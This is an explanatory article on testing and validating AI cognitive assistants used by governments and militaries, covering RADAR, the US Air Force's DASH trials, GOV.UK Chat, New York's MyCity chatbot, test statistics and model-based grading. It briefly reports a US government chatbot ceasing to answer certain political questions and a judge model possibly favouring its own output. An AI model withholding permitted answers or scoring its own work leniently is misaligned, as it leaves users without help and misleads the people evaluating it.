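# Verification and Validation of Cognitive Assistants in Government and Defence

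## What cognitive assistants are and what has to be shown about them

A cognitive assistant is software that helps a person with mental work, such as finding information, planning or deciding, and leaves that person responsible for the result. Welfare caseworkers use such software to look up eligibility rules, and air forces are testing it with officers who plan battles. Before a government lets its staff depend on an assistant, somebody has to verify and validate it. Verification checks that the system meets its written specification. Validation checks that it serves its intended purpose for its real users in its real setting, which it may fail to do even if it meets the specification.

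### Between a tool and a system that acts alone

A cognitive assistant does part of the thinking, for instance by picking out the rule that looks relevant or by drafting a plan, and a person then accepts, changes or rejects what it offers. This places it between a plain tool and an autonomous system. A search box over a policy manual is a plain tool because it returns pages and leaves the official to read them, work out which rule applies and decide. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), a US Department of Defense rulebook for testing military AI, defines autonomous systems by their authority "to make decisions independently without human intervention".

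Caddy, an assistant for customer service and advice workers in Britain, is a civil example. An adviser sends it a client's question, and it drafts an answer, with references, from the material its operators have given it. According to *Introducing Caddy*, the project's own documentation, an experienced supervisor reviews the draft before it reaches the adviser, so two people see it before the client does.

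The US Air Force tried out military cognitive assistants in 2025, in the third of its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH 3). Seven teams, six of them from industry, brought software that proposes courses of action, which are sequences of moves that would carry out a commander's intent. For example, the software might propose several routes for a bomber, together with the refuelling and suppression of air defences each route needs. American, Canadian and British operators used the tools in a simulated battle. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the software produced options in under a minute, while people took around 19 minutes, and that people kept the final decision.

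The boundary between assisting and deciding is blurry. An official who approves every suggestion within two seconds is still formally in charge, but the software is more or less deciding. An organisation chart can show who is responsible, but someone has to measure whether that person exercises any judgement.

### From PAL to language models

The term "cognitive assistant" was in official use by July 2003, when DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, launched a programme to build an "enduring personalized cognitive assistant". DARPA (2003) announced it as the Perceptive Assistant that Learns (PAL), later renamed the Personalized Assistant that Learns. The programme funded Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute SRI International to build two assistants, RADAR and CALO. Both were supposed to learn by interacting with their users and taking their advice, so their behaviour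 would keep changing after any test. DARPA promised experiments and structured evaluations every year, and it expected the researchers to use the software themselves during development to make sure that it met users' needs. This is an easy way to find annoyances, but computer scientists are not representative of the staff officers who might use such an assistant.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, held symposia on cognitive assistance in government in Arlington, Virginia, each November from 2015 to 2017. Many of the organisers came from IBM and from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. According to *Cognitive Assistance in Government and Public Sector Applications* (Howell, Stein and colleagues, 2016), they wanted to review existing projects and draw up a research agenda from the gaps. AAAI's collection of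 the 2015 papers covers contracting, legal documents and intelligence analysis. Topics in the 2017 collection include administrative adjudication, the operational safety of a "digital copilot" and the implications of generative models for government.

Researchers never quite agreed on what cognitive assistance is. In a footnote to its call for papers, AAAI (2016) described it as a way to improve performance on complex, information-heavy tasks by treating people and machines as "complementary co-systems". A year later, AAAI (2017) said the term "still lacks a precise definition" and listed some of its older names, including augmented intelligence, intelligence amplification and cognitive prostheses. The 2017 call was clearer about why cognitive assistants would suit government. Government experts need years to master complex rules, they serve people who know less and need help urgently, and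 the law requires that help to be accurate and on time. These conditions also make a wrong answer more serious. The organisers asked for work on safety, dependability and risk management, and wanted panels to discuss what would count as success. In effect, they were treating how to verify and validate an assistant as an open question.

Another hope in the 2016 call was that research would "get us beyond enhanced search". Language models, programs that learn to write by training on very large bodies of text, did that, and most of today's assistants run on them. Some assistants answer one question at a time. Others are agents, which combine a language model with tools, memory and a loop that lets them take several steps towards a goal.

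The term "assistant" is used in different ways. *VISION* (2024), a paper on software for operating scientific instruments, reserves it for language-model modules that run in a fixed order, and uses "agent" for modules that interact repeatedly and adapt. That distinction concerns how the software works and is independent of who is responsible. An agent that searches ten databases unprompted and then presents options to a commander is still a cognitive assistant, because the commander decides. The Pentagon's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, has this form. The distinction still matters for testing, because testers can check each step of a fixed sequence in turn, whereas an agent chooses its steps while it runs.

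### Verification, validation and the decision to use a system

An invented example shows how the two checks can give different results. A benefits office buys an assistant for its caseworkers. For any question about eligibility, the specification requires the assistant to quote the rule in force, word for word and with its paragraph number, at least 98% of the time. Testers ask it 500 questions for which lawyers have already recorded the right rule, and it quotes the right rule 495 times, or 99%. The office has therefore verified the assistant against this requirement.

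The office then gives two groups of caseworkers the same set of closed cases, for which its reviewers know the correct outcomes. The group without the assistant decides 80% of the cases correctly, compared with 74% for the group with it. The quotations are as accurate as before, but many of these cases depend on an exception in a paragraph other than the one quoted. Caseworkers without the assistant leaf through the manual and often find the exception by chance, while those with an exact quotation on the screen stop looking. The assistant meets its specification but makes decisions worse, so the office cannot validate it.

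The specification was at fault, and a better one would have required the exceptions as well, but the office discovered the omission only by watching caseworkers use the software. A longer specification would have had omissions of its own, so validation has to test the specification as well as the software.

Test and evaluation means gathering evidence about a system's behaviour and judging it against stated criteria. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), a review of 240 documented test practices, separates testing and evaluation from the fielding decision that follows. Testing generates data, here the 80% and the 74%. Evaluation is the judgement of those data. If the office had said in advance that accuracy must not fall, the assistant fails. In the fielding decision, a responsible authority decides whether to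 put a system into use or keep it there. That authority usually sits outside the test organisation and also weighs need, cost and schedule. The head of the benefits office might send the assistant back to the supplier, or allow it only for the simplest claims because a backlog of unpaid claims also does harm.

Real experiments have found milder versions of the same gap. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles hard multiple-choice questions about food stamps. Unaided caseworkers got 49% right. The researchers wrote the chatbot's correct and incorrect suggestions in advance so that they could control its accuracy. A chatbot that was right 96 to 100% of the time raised the caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, but they did not always follow its correct suggestions. On the hardest questions,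 caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions scored 65%, against 22% for the unaided group. On easy questions, which unaided caseworkers handled best, an incorrect suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds. A benchmark score for the chatbot alone would have shown neither effect. The experiment did not fully reproduce office conditions, since the researchers asked participants not to consult Google or any other outside tool.

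Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, describe a result closer to the invented case. With Colorado's labour department, they built an assistant that drafts follow-up questions for officials who decide unemployment claims. The officials rated it highly, and the work done with it was substantially better than the historical record. Many agencies would have adopted it on that basis. But in a randomised trial on real past cases, it improved neither quality nor efficiency over a control group that worked without it, although it may have made different officials' work more alike. The control group probably also beat the historical record, perhaps because people take more care when they know they are in a trial. Users' approval and the comparison with past work were both real evidence, but both were misleading about whether the assistant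 improved the work, which was what mattered to the agency.

Errors in this work affect people who did not choose the software. Magesh and colleagues describe a model that Michigan began using in 2013 to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. It led to false accusations against more than 20,000 claimants, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000.

None of these definitions is specific to AI. In *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, an article in a reference work for systems engineers, Pullum argues that verification and validation mean the same for an AI component as for any other, but that the methods must change. The first difficulty the article lists from a survey of engineers is the lack of a test oracle, a way to tell whether an output is right. The invented benefits office could use its lawyers' list of rules as an oracle, but no such list exists for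 battle plans.

### Three levels of test

A test result describes a test article, the exact version and configuration of the system that was tested. A modern assistant has three possible test articles, one inside the other, which Richard and colleagues call the model, the agent and the deployed system.

The model is the language model as it comes from the supplier. The benefits office could test it with an exam on benefits law. The agent is the model plus everything built around it, here a database of rules, a search tool, stored notes and standing instructions. Testing the agent can uncover faults that the exam cannot, such as a search tool that fetches last year's rules, even if the model then reasons about them correctly. Errors can also build up over a chain of steps, because each output becomes the next input. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps, each step goes right 99% of the time independently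 of the rest, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake. The whole chain then goes right with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. This number is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and agents sometimes catch their own mistakes, but it shows why a good score for single answers does not transfer to long tasks.

The deployed system is the agent together with the people who use it and the organisation around them. The drop from 80% to 74% in the invented office occurs only in this whole system, so no test of the software alone could have found it. Richard and colleagues add that introducing an agent changes who decides what and who knows what, which alters how well the team performs even if the technology stays the same. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) concludes that testers, who used to ask whether a component returned the correct output, now have to ask what evidence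 justifies trust in the whole system over realistic sequences of actions and under realistic conditions.

Under the Pentagon's test manual, operational testers may test an AI model on its own but must test it as part of the larger system, including how it works with its human operators. The December 2024 edition does not apply to generative AI, so it excludes assistants built on language models until the Department of Defense considers its procedures for them mature enough.

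The levels also help in interpreting published results. In DASH 3, 97% of the options produced by the best AI tool were viable and tactically valid, against 48% for people working by hand. This compares the best tool with people in general, and Breaking Defense (2026) accordingly wrote that "at least one" of the algorithms made fewer errors than the humans did. More importantly, the 97% figure measures the quality of the software's proposals, not whether commanders who have the tool make better decisions, which is a question about the deployed system.

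The DASH 3 simulation also could not fully represent weather, so the organisers fed in effects such as airfield closures by hand. In the previous sprint, in the summer of 2025, software that helped to match weapons to targets produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the software's options were usable. In an interview for The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor being proposed for a cloudy day. The 97% is therefore decent evidence that the best tool can produce sound plans quickly in the simulation, but weak evidence about whether it avoids the kind of mistake Claude described.

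A result at any of the three levels also has a date on it, since an assistant can change after its test in four ways, each of which can leave the old results describing a system that no longer exists:

- it learns from use;
- it stores memory of earlier work;
- its supplier replaces the model;
- its users and surroundings change.

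## Checking the assistant's outputs against a specification

Suppose for now that an assistant never changes. Testers can then verify it most directly by asking it questions and comparing its answers with the specification. An assistant that answers questions about official rules should be an easy case, because the rules are already written down.

One such rule concerns the winter fuel payment, which helps older people in Britain with heating costs. Recipients must repay it if their total taxable income is over £35,000. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guides for the public, tested this rule on GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, and described the result in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The assistant said no when asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay the money. That is right if the pension is the person's only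 income, but another £4,000 in rental income would take them over the threshold. Further down, the answer suggested checking this and linked to the correct guidance, but LITRG worried that people would read only the first line.

### Turning a rule into test cases

Whether that answer counts as a failure depends on the requirement. "Answers must be accurate" is too vague to test, since one tester would pass the £33,000 answer for its caveat and another would fail it for its first line. A testable version might have two parts. If the question contains every fact the rule depends on, the answer must give the correct verdict and link to the guidance. If a fact is missing, the answer must name it before giving any verdict. The £33,000 answer clearly fails the second part, so whoever writes the requirement decides much of the score before testing starts.

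The Government Digital Service, which builds GOV.UK Chat, evaluates it against six criteria: groundedness (the answer sticks to the GOV.UK pages the system retrieved), relevance and answer rate, factual accuracy, factual completeness, reliability, and reputational safety (*Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). Every new version had to improve at least one of them without making any other worse. This rule is sensible because improving one criterion can worsen another; for example, an assistant that refuses every hard question becomes more accurate but less useful.

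The tester next divides the possible questions into classes whose members the assistant should treat alike, so that a few can stand for the rest. For the winter fuel rule, the classes might include questions that give a total income below the threshold, those that give one above it, those that give only part of the income, and those about something else. Conventional testing depends on this step. As Richard and colleagues point out, testers don't need to list everything a system might do, but they must divide up its behaviour well enough for a sample to represent the whole.

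Language models make the classes unreliable. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) gives an example from MyCity, the city's chatbot. Auditors asked it for "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" and got nothing useful. When they moved "kid" to the end, they got a detailed answer. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response. A sensible tester would put these questions in the same class. A conventional program would probably process them with the same lines of code, but a language model is not guaranteed to handle them alike. Testers therefore have to vary the wording as well as the facts, and include wording typical of people who are still learning English.

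Within each class, the edges are the best places to look for faults, because it is easy to confuse "over £35,000" with "£35,000 or over". A tester would try incomes of £34,999, £35,000 and £35,001, and dates just before and after a rule change.

Some faults appear only when two conditions coincide, such as an income just over the threshold and a question that states it per month. Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 22,066 questions built from GOV.UK pages, each with an imaginary asker. Askers vary by age (five groups), education (five levels), part of the United Kingdom (four), and digital literacy, profession and household income (three each), giving 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2,700 possible askers. Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values occur together at least once,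 which takes 25 well-chosen askers. This is the minimum, since age and education alone make 25 pairs. The method can miss a fault that needs three conditions at once.

### Checking every case instead of a sample

If an assistant consists of explicit rules, testers can sometimes do better than sampling. They translate the rules into a mathematical model and have a program called a model checker search every state the model can reach.

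Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, checked the outputs of a software copilot in a simulated air taxi against a specification. The copilot compares three sources of position data (GPS, lidar and an inertial unit), warns the pilot if one looks unreliable, and proposes other landing sites if the pad is blocked. The pilot makes the final decision. The researchers wrote the copilot in Soar, a cognitive architecture (a framework for building agents that reason somewhat as people do). A Soar agent consists of if-then rules. For instance, one of the copilot's rules proposes the takeoff operation if the aircraft is in its takeoff state, in vertical flight mode and at a throttle setting below 0.9.

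A translator then rewrote the rules in the language of nuXmv, a model checker. The "if" part of each rule became a condition on a step from one state to the next, and the "then" part became the new values of the variables. The researchers also had to state each requirement as a formula. One requirement is, roughly, that the copilot must not switch sensors until a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees. If the checker finds a sequence of steps that violates the formula, it prints the sequence as a counterexample. If no such sequence exists, the requirement holds for every possible run of the model.

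The team ran 24 such queries on the faulty-sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing. Through these queries, simulation and a separate analysis of how pilot and copilot interact, they found nine errors. Five were in the copilot's design, one in its requirements, one in what the researchers expected of the pilot, and two in the translator. One of the design errors was a boundary fault. The rules covered throttle settings below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, so the throttle went past its maximum of 1.0. A more worrying design error was that the copilot could recommend switching to a sensor without checking that it was reliable.

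A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the model and its assumptions. When the researchers left out their description of how the aircraft behaves, the checker produced counterexamples in which the throttle was fully open and the aircraft stayed on the ground. At one point, a variable with the wrong type caused the checker to report false properties as proved. The results for the pilot and copilot as a team also assume that the pilot responds to every warning, which nobody can prove. *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, a later account of the project, adds an analysis of fault conditions.

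None of this works for a large language model. The translator worked because a Soar rule is a readable statement about named variables. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and not even its developers can interpret them or identify which ones represent "income over £35,000". Testers therefore mostly have to observe what the model does with inputs they select.

A language model that distinguishes 50,000 word fragments can receive about 10^94 different questions of 20 fragments. That number alone does not rule out formal verification, because the model checker nuXmv can handle even infinite models by reasoning about whole sets of states at once. But nuXmv needs formulas that describe those sets and a formula for the requirement, and nobody knows how to write "the answer does not mislead a pensioner" as a formula over a language model's weights. Ordinary code can easily check a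 few narrow requirements, such as whether every link in an answer works and whether every quotation appears word for word on the cited page. Testers have to check the other requirements by sampling answers.

### How many questions are enough

If an assistant fails on each question with probability p, independently of the others, it gets n questions right in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. After n questions with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. It therefore takes about 300 questions with no failures to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

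Tests with a few failures need a slightly longer calculation. The invented benefits office required correct quotations at least 98% of the time and counted 495 correct out of 500 as a pass. But an assistant that was wrong 2% of the time would make five errors or fewer in about 6.5% of such tests. The office therefore fell just short of 95% confidence that its assistant met the requirement, though it would have reached that level with four errors. A specification should state the required confidence as well as the required rate.

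Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so it is tempting to ask each question repeatedly and count every run. But the runs are correlated, because a question that trips up the assistant once will probably do so again. A standard correction from survey statistics gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per question and r is the correlation between runs of the same question. With 300 questions run 10 times each and r = 0.5, the 3,000 runs count as 3,000/5.5, or about 545. A clean result then supports a failure rate below about 0.55%, rather than 0.1%. Further repetition barely helps, since at this correlation 300 questions can never count as more than 600, however often the testers ask them. They need new questions. (Repeats are still the only way to find out whether the assistant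 is consistent.)

Different questions about the same material also provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. Majithia and colleagues, for example, generated 22,066 questions, nine from each GOV.UK page, and a model that misunderstands a page may well get several of its nine questions wrong.

The 3/n rule also applies only to questions like those in the test. A set full of boundary cases is good for finding faults but is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will meet one. To estimate that, testers need a second set, drawn at random from real use. Pilots can mislead in the same way. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Open Rights Group, found that a Home Office tool for summarising asylum cases had higher error rates in spot checks during live use than in the pilot. The group also complains that experts checked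 just 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The low percentage is less of a problem than it sounds, because the precision of an estimated error rate depends almost entirely on how many summaries the experts check and how they choose them. A random sample of 1,000 from 300,000 summaries would give nearly as precise an estimate as a random sample of 1,000 from 10,000.

### Who says what the right answer is

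These calculations all depend on somebody being able to recognise a failure. The oracle for the copilot was a formula, but for questions about law or policy it usually has to be a reference answer or an expert.

The Government Digital Service uses published guidance as its standard. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content. Grading is practical because assessors can check answers against the guidance. But guidance only summarises the law, so an assistant can reproduce it perfectly and still mislead someone whose case falls under an omitted exception. A court would have the final say on whether an answer was correct, but courts hear few cases and may take years.

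Experts also disagree, and a high rate of agreement can hide how much. For example, two lawyers might grade the same 100 answers, each passing 90 and failing 10, and give the same grade to 86. But if each had failed 10 answers at random, they would have agreed on about 82. Of the 17 answers that at least one of them failed, they both failed only three. With graders like these, a rise in the pass rate from 90% to 93% might only reflect a change of lawyer.

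The usual remedy is to have experts grade independently, report how often they agree, and have another expert settle the differences. However, forcing a verdict on every question would be wrong.

Where the rules really are unclear, the better requirement is for the assistant to say so and refer the person to someone who can decide.

For some questions, the dispute is whether the assistant should answer at all. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) describes a chatbot that the US government launched on America.gov on 29 September 2026. At first it contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, but within two days it had stopped answering certain political questions. An accuracy score that covers only the answers given would not reflect this change, so refusals are worth counting separately.

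### Using a model as the judge

Expert grading is slow, so testers increasingly use a second language model instead. In Majithia and colleagues' benchmark, one model generated questions and expected answers from GOV.UK pages. Another model split each answer under test into single claims and checked each claim against the facts in the expected answer.

The score, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the judge finds supported. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, with a maximum of 1. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the expected answer contains five facts, and the judge finds support for six of an answer's ten claims, precision is 0.6, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.75. Recall can be 1 even when an expected fact is missing. In this example, the six supported claims might cover only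 four of the five facts, and the missing fact could be the exception that decides the case.

These are some of the results for models that saw no example answers beforehand:

| Model | Mean F1 | Median F1 | Average extra claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (also the judge) | 0.84 | 0.92 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 5.4 |
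| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 14.2 |

ChatGPT 5.2 has the best median of these five and the worst mean. Its typical answer scored very well, but enough of its answers scored badly to pull down the average. For a public service the bad answers matter more. (The researchers tested the ChatGPT models on only 500 questions, compared with 7,355 for most of the others.)

Two results give reason to doubt the judge, Llama 3.1 8B. This small model from 2024 came third out of eleven in the test it was marking, just behind a larger model from the same family. Majithia and colleagues warn that a preference for its own output may have raised its score. The figures for Claude 4.5 Haiku are also odd. Its answers made almost 17 more claims than the expected answers, which average about 500 characters, yet a mean F1 of 0.87 requires the judge to have accepted roughly three quarters of the claims or more.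 Either many claims restated the same facts or the judge accepted claims too readily. The researchers compared 100 outputs with human judgement and reported strong agreement and little overlap between claims, which counts against both explanations and leaves the figures unexplained. A check of 100 outputs is also too small to rule out an error rate of a few per cent.

A judge's errors can also hide differences between assistants. Suppose a judge passes 98% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. An assistant that is right 90% of the time will then score 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 92%, and one that is right 80% of the time will score about 86%, so a ten-point gap shrinks to about six. Testers can correct for this if they know both pass rates, but measuring those rates requires experts to grade a sample with plenty of wrong answers, so a model judge reduces the experts' work but does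 not eliminate it.

### GOV.UK Chat and MyCity

*The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) describes internal trials of GOV.UK Chat in which colleagues tried to break the system, followed by a test with a dozen users and a pilot with 1,000 invited users. Two public pilots came later. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web, and the team scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in an app, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the assistant's scope.

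Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and the assistant now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% refers to answers given, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer. Many of the "inaccurate" answers were incomplete rather than false, but in benefits or tax an omission can do as much harm as a falsehood. All 508 attempts recorded in the pilots to trick the assistant into an inappropriate response failed. If these were independent trials, the 3/n rule would put the success rate of such attacks below 0.6%, but attackers learn from each other and try new methods.

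In its own test, which used a much smaller sample, LITRG found accuracy below 90% on tax. The assistant dealt well with a question about £5,000 of bank interest. But it said that no capital gains tax would arise if someone gave a house to their sister, although tax law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value. Both findings could be right. If a tenth of all questions were about tax and the assistant got 70% of those right, it would need only about 92% on the rest to average 90%. A score for each class of question would be more useful to taxpayers than the average.

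The government judged the evidence good enough to release the assistant. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that in May 2026 it became available to anyone signed in to the app, which had 563,000 registered users.

New York launched the MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to help business owners with city rules. In 2024 journalists tested it with questions whose answers they could look up. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and shops that they could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage. The city added disclaimers, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer.

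The Comptroller's auditors examined the chatbot again in 2025. They asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line, and the chatbot replied that it had no information. When they repeated the question, it gave a detailed answer. The city's technology office had reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had left 23 unanswered. Yet the office maintained that accuracy was consistently above 95%. The auditors found that the office had divided by the number of prompts recorded with a response, rather than the number of questions asked. When divided by questions asked, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%, and this calculation still left out answers that the office had labelled "Room for Improvement".

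The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. Of the 70 people who rated an answer in July and August, 50 rated it negatively, which the auditors reported as 71%. The office preferred to divide the negative ratings by all questions asked, which gave around 2%. Neither number is an error rate, because people with a complaint are more likely to rate an answer, and those who don't rate one may be satisfied, may have been misled, or may have stopped using the assistant.

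The auditors recommended structured testing to find flaws. The office replied that it already did this and supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it, at a cost of around half a million dollars, among possible budget savings. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

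## Measuring whether people do better with the assistant

An assistant's accuracy, measured on its own, is a poor guide to how well people work with it. RADAR, an assistant that Carnegie Mellon University built for DARPA's PAL programme, read a user's e-mail, picked out the tasks and helped to complete them. In a test in August 2008, its classifier found only 47 of the 102 task labels it should have applied to a set of e-mails, and added six wrong ones. But Faulring, Mohnkern and colleagues (2009), in *The Design and Evaluation of User Interfaces*, report that novices with the full assistant scored 37% higher on a simulated office job than novices with a version that had learned nothing. The classifier missed so many labels partly because the developers had tuned it to leave out doubtful tasks, which users could add themselves. They worried that false tasks would confuse novices.

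Colorado's unemployment officials, by contrast, rated their assistant highly, but their work was no better with it. Validation therefore has to compare the finished work of people who use the assistant with that of people who don't.

### Three groups for an assistant that learns

Comparing a group that uses the assistant with a group that uses the old tools is enough if the assistant stays the same. If it learns, the group using it may do better because the assistant has learned something useful or because the software is better designed than the old tools, for instance by showing an e-mail and the relevant form side by side. An agency needs to know which, because a good layout helps on the first day, while learning takes time and may not carry over to another office.

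A third group, which uses the assistant with learning switched off, separates the two. Let O be the average score with ordinary tools, N the score with the non-learning assistant and L the score with the learning one. Then:

L − O = (N − O) + (L − N)

The left side is the total gain. N − O is the part that comes from design and built-in knowledge, and L − N is the part from learning. Without the N group, developers can credit learning with benefits that come from a tidy screen. The O group is also needed because learning may look valuable when it has only brought a bad product up to the level of Outlook.

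Testers also have to decide what counts as learning. *The RADAR Test Methodology* (Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues, 2006) counted only what the software picked up through normal use. Copying the specifications of every campus building into RADAR at once counted as engineering, so both the learning and non-learning versions kept that information. If RADAR worked out that it needed one room's capacity and asked the user, who looked it up, that was learning, and the non-learning version did not get the information. For an assistant built on a language model, the closest equivalent to the non-learning version is probably the same model with an empty memory.

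### The RADAR test of 2005 and 2006

The researchers recruited participants through a university website. The participants took over from a conference planner who was suddenly unavailable. The four-day conference had more than 130 talks and posters, and most of its rooms had just become unusable for a day and a half. The planner's inbox held 107 messages, 42 of them irrelevant. Participants had to move events to other rooms, change catering and equipment orders, correct the website and send the conference chair a briefing. After half an hour of instruction, they had two hours to do this, with a break in the middle.

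One group had Outlook, a spreadsheet with the schedule, a room-booking site and the conference website. The other two had RADAR, which ran on top of Outlook and included a program that optimised the schedule. Junior members of the project, most of whom knew little about machine learning, had already trained the learning version by using it.

Outside evaluators designed the crisis, within limits agreed beforehand, so the developers could not tailor RADAR to its details. They also designed the score, which ran from 0 to 1. The schedule counted for two thirds, with penalties for overspending and for asking other people to give up their rooms. The website and the briefing counted for a sixth each.

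The 29 people with ordinary tools scored an average of 0.507, the 34 with non-learning RADAR 0.534, and the 32 with learning RADAR 0.633. Learning accounted for 0.099 of the total gain of 0.126, or nearly four fifths. The remaining 0.027 may be due to chance. Steinfeld and colleagues give its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two sets of tools were equally good, as just under 0.088. That misses the usual 5% threshold, although they call all the differences significant. The p-value for the gain from learning was below 0.0001.

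Group size explains much of this. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and d is the difference that testers want to detect. It gives them an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% level. In the 2008 test, s was 0.072 for the non-learning group. If scores in 2006 had a similar spread, 9 people per group would have been enough to detect a gain of 0.099, but a gain of 0.027 would have needed about 114. With about 30 per group, the researchers could easily see the effect of learning, but they had little chance of finding out whether RADAR was any use before it had learned.

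### Weak points in the design

The group with ordinary tools worked in the autumn of 2005, and both RADAR groups worked in the spring of 2006. A contractor scored the first group, and the project's own test team scored both RADAR groups with the contractor's software, under outside oversight. The overall gain of 0.126 therefore includes any effect of the change in season or scorers. These changes should not affect the 0.099 gain for learning, since both RADAR groups had the same season and scorers.

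The researchers also assigned tools by session rather than by person. Everyone in a session of up to about 15 people had the same tools, so a muddled introduction or a noisy room could affect half a group at once. The correction for repeated runs of one question applies here too, with people in place of runs and sessions in place of questions. If 32 people came in sessions of 11, and scores within a session had a correlation of 0.1, they would count as only 32/(1 + 10 × 0.1) = 16 independent people. The result for learning would probably survive that, but the analysis treated participants as independent and so overstated its certainty. (The team did spread sessions over the week where it could, and found no sign that starting times mattered.)

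Exclusions are a smaller worry. The team dropped people who fell asleep or whose software failed, and one person who deliberately disrupted the test. The outside evaluator reviewed the results of people with doubtful English before deciding whether to exclude them. It is safer to decide before anyone has seen the scores, because people can easily find good reasons to drop a participant whose scores they dislike.

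Participants found the ordinary tools easier to use, rating them 3.6 on a seven-point scale where lower is better, compared with 4.6 for each version of RADAR. They therefore did better work with the software they found harder to use, the reverse of what happened in Colorado. An agency should still take such ratings seriously, because staff who dislike a tool may stop using it, which participants in a two-hour paid test could hardly do.

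Only 28% of the people with learning RADAR wrote a briefing, compared with 56% of those with the non-learning version. Steinfeld and colleagues think this was mainly because of how people chose to divide their time. A missing briefing lost them at most a sixth of the marks. But if the conference chair had needed the briefing to make decisions and regarded the job as a failure without it, learning would have halved the success rate. The same two hours of work can therefore count for or against the assistant, depending on how the scoring weights each part. The people who rely on the finished work should help set those weights before the test.

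Finally, nobody in the test had to keep using RADAR while it learned. A new user in a real office would start with something like the non-learning version, whose benefit was uncertain, and would have to keep using it until it had learned enough to be clearly useful. In *RADAR*, a 2008 paper on the project, Freed, Carbonell and colleagues call users' patience during this period perhaps the biggest unknown.

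### Comparison with a human assistant

An office could hire a human assistant instead of using RADAR, so a comparison with Outlook alone is not enough. In the project's third year, the researchers added a group of 20 people who had ordinary tools and a human assistant. The ten assistants, all members of the experiment team, shared the work and reminded participants of urgent tasks. This group averaged 0.525. People using RADAR without learning did about as well, averaging 0.534, while those using RADAR with learning averaged 0.705.

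These are the published averages, with the number of people in brackets:

| Test | Ordinary tools | Ordinary tools and human assistant | RADAR, no learning | RADAR, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2, Steinfeld and colleagues | 0.507 (29) | – | 0.534 (34) | 0.633 (32) |
| Year 2, Freed and colleagues | 0.402 (18) | – | 0.509 (18) | 0.630 (18) |
| Year 3, Freed and colleagues | 0.409 (31) | 0.525 (20) | 0.534 (42) | 0.705 (32) |
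| August 2008, Faulring and colleagues | – | – | 0.550 (23) | 0.754 (28) |

I would not conclude from this that RADAR was better than a secretary.

Two thirds of the score depended on the schedule, and RADAR had a program to optimise it, while the human pairs had a spreadsheet. A human assistant might have helped more with a task that involved telephone calls or difficult colleagues. The 0.525 figure also depends on how good the ten human assistants were, since each worked with about two participants. These assistants were members of the team that developed RADAR.

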